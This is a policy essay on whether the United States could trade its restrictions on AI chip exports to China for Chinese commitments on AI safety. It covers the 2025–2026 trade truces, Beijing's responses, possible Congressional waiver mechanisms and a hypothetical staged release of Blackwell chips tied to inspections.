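The trade truce that Trump and Xi reached in South Korea in 2025 shows how much China will concede in a broad deal. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists ten Chinese actions. China would suspend its new rare earth controls and issue general licenses for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite. It would also end its investigations of American chip companies, buy soybeans and restrict the chemicals used to make fentanyl.

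In return, the United States cut one tariff by ten percentage points, kept other tariff increases on hold, and suspended measures against Chinese shipbuilding. It also suspended the BIS rule on subsidiaries of listed companies for a year. These concessions included no AI chips and no commitment on AI. The two governments exchanged everything together, so it is impossible to say what China would have given for the suspension of the subsidiaries rule alone.

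Washington also held back other measures to protect the truce. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, reports that in December 2025 the administration paused plans to sanction China for Salt Typhoon, a hacking campaign against American phone networks. Officials worried that sanctions would hurt the trade deal.

Trump went to Beijing in May 2026, and Jensen Huang joined the delegation at the last minute. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said there had been no discussion of chip export controls, though many observers had expected the two leaders to discuss chips. Trump said the two sides had talked about working together on AI safety standards. China announced an AI dialogue without giving a date, and the United States did not announce a dialogue at the time.

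MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributes the silence on chips partly to Beijing feeling less urgency to get relief. Beijing may also have had less to ask for, since BIS cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s that month. *Predictability Without Breakthrough*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, notes that neither side announced new tariffs or export controls.

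Xi's September visit to Washington went further on AI. The official Chinese list in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) includes an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits," with the next exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. It also covers tariffs and drug enforcement, but not chips. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

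China agreed to talk about AI without receiving any announced concession on chips. That is encouraging, but a dialogue and an incident channel require both governments to give up very little. Letting foreign inspectors into Chinese data centers would be a much larger concession, and nothing in these talks shows what Beijing would want in return.

The talks were also at an early stage. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* reports that Paul Triolo, a partner at a consulting firm, expected the two sides to start by defining basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier AI model. Until they agree on that definition, they can't write a limit on such models that either side could check. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was due to lead the American side, also speaks for Washington on the trade truce, which would make it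 easier to combine AI and trade in one deal.

*Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) reported that the two governments extended their trade truce by only two months, so it now expires around 10 January 2027. They left technology restrictions, among other questions, for the next round of talks. If Trump signs the defense bill in late December, he would enter that round having just lost the power to license Blackwell chips.

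### What does Beijing's response reveal?

The Chinese embassy in Washington condemned the three chip bills in July 2026, after senators agreed to put them in the defense bill. Its spokesperson, Liu Chang, said Beijing "firmly reject[s]" adding negative content about China to the draft, according to Chow. Liu told the United States to stop "blocking and hobbling Chinese companies" and to respect free trade rules. Roll Call quotes an earlier government statement that such measures "would severely undermine the international economic and trade order".

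These statements are weak evidence of what China would concede in exchange for relief. The embassy didn't offer anything in return for dropping the bills or threaten a specific response. Beijing objects in similar terms to most American export controls, including ones that do it little harm.

China's own limits on buying American chips are better evidence, because they hurt Chinese companies. According to Khawam, China lobbied the Biden administration hard for more powerful chips. But after the Trump administration allowed sales of the H20 and H200, Beijing limited Chinese companies' purchases. When it later let some of them import H200s, it reportedly made them buy Chinese chips as well.

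In May, CSIS found no reports of any H200 having reached China, but purchases then grew. Nvidia made $2.4 billion of licensed sales there in the three months to late October. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the more than 879,000 that BIS had approved.

Some analysts think Beijing was holding out for something better. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called its refusal to allow imports "almost certainly a negotiating tactic," because Chinese companies are so short of computing power. AJ Kourabi of the research firm SemiAnalysis thinks China wants both its own chip industry and the best foreign chips it can get in the meantime.

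Chinese officials and commentators put more weight on self-sufficiency. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, told state media that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better". Asia Times (2026) describes a consensus among Chinese commentators that more American controls would only push Chinese companies to build their own AI ecosystem. Those commentators have a reason to make the controls sound useless, but the government has backed the argument with spending and limits on purchases.

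Beijing most likely wants a limited number of good chips and doesn't want its companies to depend on them. If its limits on purchases were only a tactic, it would probably have asked for Blackwells when Trump visited in May. Greer's account suggests that it didn't, though Chinese officials could have raised the subject at another time. More H200 licenses would therefore be a weak offer. Blackwells would be worth more, but Beijing might restrict purchases of those too.

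China seems to value avoiding new restrictions more than lifting old ones. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) concludes that Beijing is "looking to forestall new U.S. tariffs and export controls" while it deals with economic problems at home. In 2025 China made concessions in two deals that removed American restrictions only weeks old, one on design software and the other on subsidiaries.

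A president can easily offer a pause on new rules, but would struggle to make it last. BIS published its rule on overseas data centers in November 2026, two months after Xi's visit and with the truce still in force. The defense bill would weaken the offer further, because it would require BIS to write new rules on tracking and perhaps on equipment. A president could promise not to go beyond what Congress had ordered, but could not guarantee that Congress wouldn't order more.

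### How could Congress leave room for an exchange?

Congress could keep the Blackwell ban and still let a president trade part of it for commitments on AI. The simplest way is a waiver that the president could use only after certifying, for example, that inspectors had visited named data centers within the past 90 days and that US intelligence agencies had found no breach. A president couldn't meet those conditions without Chinese cooperation, just as Ford couldn't meet the Jackson–Vanik conditions without Soviet assurances. If each certification expired after six months, sales would stop unless officials renewed it.

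Congress could also approve the outline of an exchange before the talks begin. For example, it could authorize the export of up to 100,000 Blackwell chips in return for specified commitments, and the president could show Beijing that the American side of the bargain already had legal approval. But Beijing would also learn from the law the most that Washington could offer. Congress could reduce that problem by allowing more chips in return for stronger commitments.

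Congress could instead vote on a finished agreement. The law approving it could order BIS to issue the licenses for as long as China complied, so a later president couldn't end the deal just by changing a rule. This would give China the strongest promise but take the longest. Congress would have to set up a special procedure in advance to protect the agreement from amendments and a filibuster, as it has for trade agreements.

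Any of these laws could bring controls back automatically after a breach. The Iran nuclear deal had such a procedure for United Nations sanctions. If a government in the deal complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month, although Russia and China disputed their validity.

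A chip agreement would need some protection against false alarms, so that a late visa for an inspector doesn't end a deal that both sides are otherwise keeping. The law could give China 60 days to fix a problem before its remaining licenses automatically lapsed. The lapse would stop only future deliveries, so it works best if China still has a lot to receive.

If an offer includes machines or servicing, the president should consult the Dutch and Japanese governments before making it. ASML could file a trial application to learn whether the Dutch minister would license a particular repair contract. Japanese officials could tell Washington whether they would allow the coating equipment that goes with a machine. Without consulting them, the president might promise Xi something that a Dutch minister then refuses. If consulted, though, the allies might leak the plan or ask for something in return.

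### A staged release of Blackwell chips

Suppose that early in 2027 the United States and China agree that companies in both countries will report their largest AI training runs, and that inspectors may check the records at named data centers. Congress passes an exception to the Blackwell ban that lets BIS license 100,000 B200s for those data centers in four batches. Those chips would have the processing performance of about 228,000 H200s, or roughly half of what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026.

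| Date | What inspectors must confirm first | Chips released | Chips still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2027 | China has listed the data centers, and both sides have tested the reporting system | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| December 2027 | The first chips are in the right buildings | 20,000 | 70,000 |
| June 2028 | Companies' reports match the data centers' records | 30,000 | 40,000 |
| December 2028 | The same, with no unresolved breach | 40,000 | None |

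The batches grow so that China always has a good reason to continue. Suppose breaking the agreement would be worth as much to China as 35,000 chips. After the June 2028 batch, China would still have 40,000 chips to lose, so it should keep complying. With four equal batches of 25,000, it would have only 25,000 to lose then and would do better to break the agreement.

The chips would also lose value as they aged. If they lost a quarter of their value each year, the 40,000 chips due in December 2028 would be worth about as much as 26,000 delivered at the start. That is less than the 35,000 Beijing could gain by breaking the deal. Congress could address this by letting BIS substitute newer chips in the later batches, although members might find that harder to accept.

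Suppose Chinese officials turn the inspectors away in May 2028. China gets 60 days to let them in, and if it refuses, the remaining licenses lapse. It keeps the 30,000 chips it has already received, equal to about 15% of a year's Chinese production, but does not get the other 70,000. Washington loses much less than if it had sent all 100,000 chips at the beginning.

The schedule also depends on the 18-month ban, which would expire in late June 2028. After that, the president could license any number of Blackwells without this agreement. China would have little reason to accept inspectors in exchange for the last batch if it could get the same chips in an ordinary trade deal. Congress would therefore have to extend the ban to keep the exchange working.

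Once China had received the last batch of chips, it would have no further deliveries to lose by breaking the agreement. To give China a continuing reason to comply, Washington could offer a benefit it can withdraw, such as permission to rent computing power in Malaysia, which BIS would renew every six months. This would need a separate exception if Congress had banned rentals.

China would also want protection against an American breach. The law could require BIS to issue each batch of licenses within 30 days of a successful inspection, and let Nvidia sue if it didn't. ECRA normally blocks most such lawsuits, so Congress would have to include the right to sue in the exception. Beijing would probably also insist that American companies let inspectors see their records, and some companies would resist.

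Inspectors could compare a data center's records with its power use and the chips in the building. The hardest problem is that a Chinese company could do a forbidden training run somewhere else, on Huawei chips. American intelligence might notice a very large data center but miss several smaller ones. The exchange would therefore give Washington good information about the chips it had sold but much weaker evidence about the rest of China's AI industry.

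### Who would trade the controls, and for what?

McGuire is the clearest opponent of any exchange. He argues that no policy on exporting AI chips to China can be "simultaneously permissive, implementable, enforceable, and protective of US national security," and wants to ban all such exports. His objection would also apply to exports made as part of an AI agreement, because the Chinese military could misuse the chips whatever Beijing had promised about safety. A small first shipment would reduce that danger but not remove it.

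Senators Chuck Schumer, Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren hold similar views, as does Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Warren summed up the three bills by saying, "Don't send chips to China, don't send equipment to make those chips to China". But these people mostly objected to sales for money or trade concessions, and some might view an exchange for inspections differently.

Trump and Howard Lutnick have treated the controls more like ordinary trade policy, as in the magnet deal and the 25% payment on H200 sales. Khawam says the administration uses chip restrictions as "a flexible instrument of trade policy". The Chinese embassy also wants the controls treated as a trade matter, but it wants Washington to drop them rather than bargain over them.

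A president who followed Sacks's argument for selling chips would give away the concession before any talks on AI safety began.

Few, if any, prominent participants in the fight over the bills have publicly asked to keep chip controls available to trade for an AI agreement. Rehman comes close by arguing for recording where large groups of chips are, but the purpose is to verify a treaty, not to sell chips in return for one. One could argue for an exchange because chips are one of the few things the United States has that China can't soon make in the same quantity, and because a shared limit on dangerous AI could be worth more than briefly delaying Chinese companies.

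Trading chips for inspections has few natural supporters in Washington. People who fear Chinese AI enough to want a safety agreement will often also oppose giving China the chips to build it, and companies that want to sell chips would prefer to do so without inspections. Senator Warren has demanded that Congress set AI export policy by law, which would at least allow a trade that Congress had approved. Its sponsors would still have to persuade senators like her that the inspections justified selling the chips.
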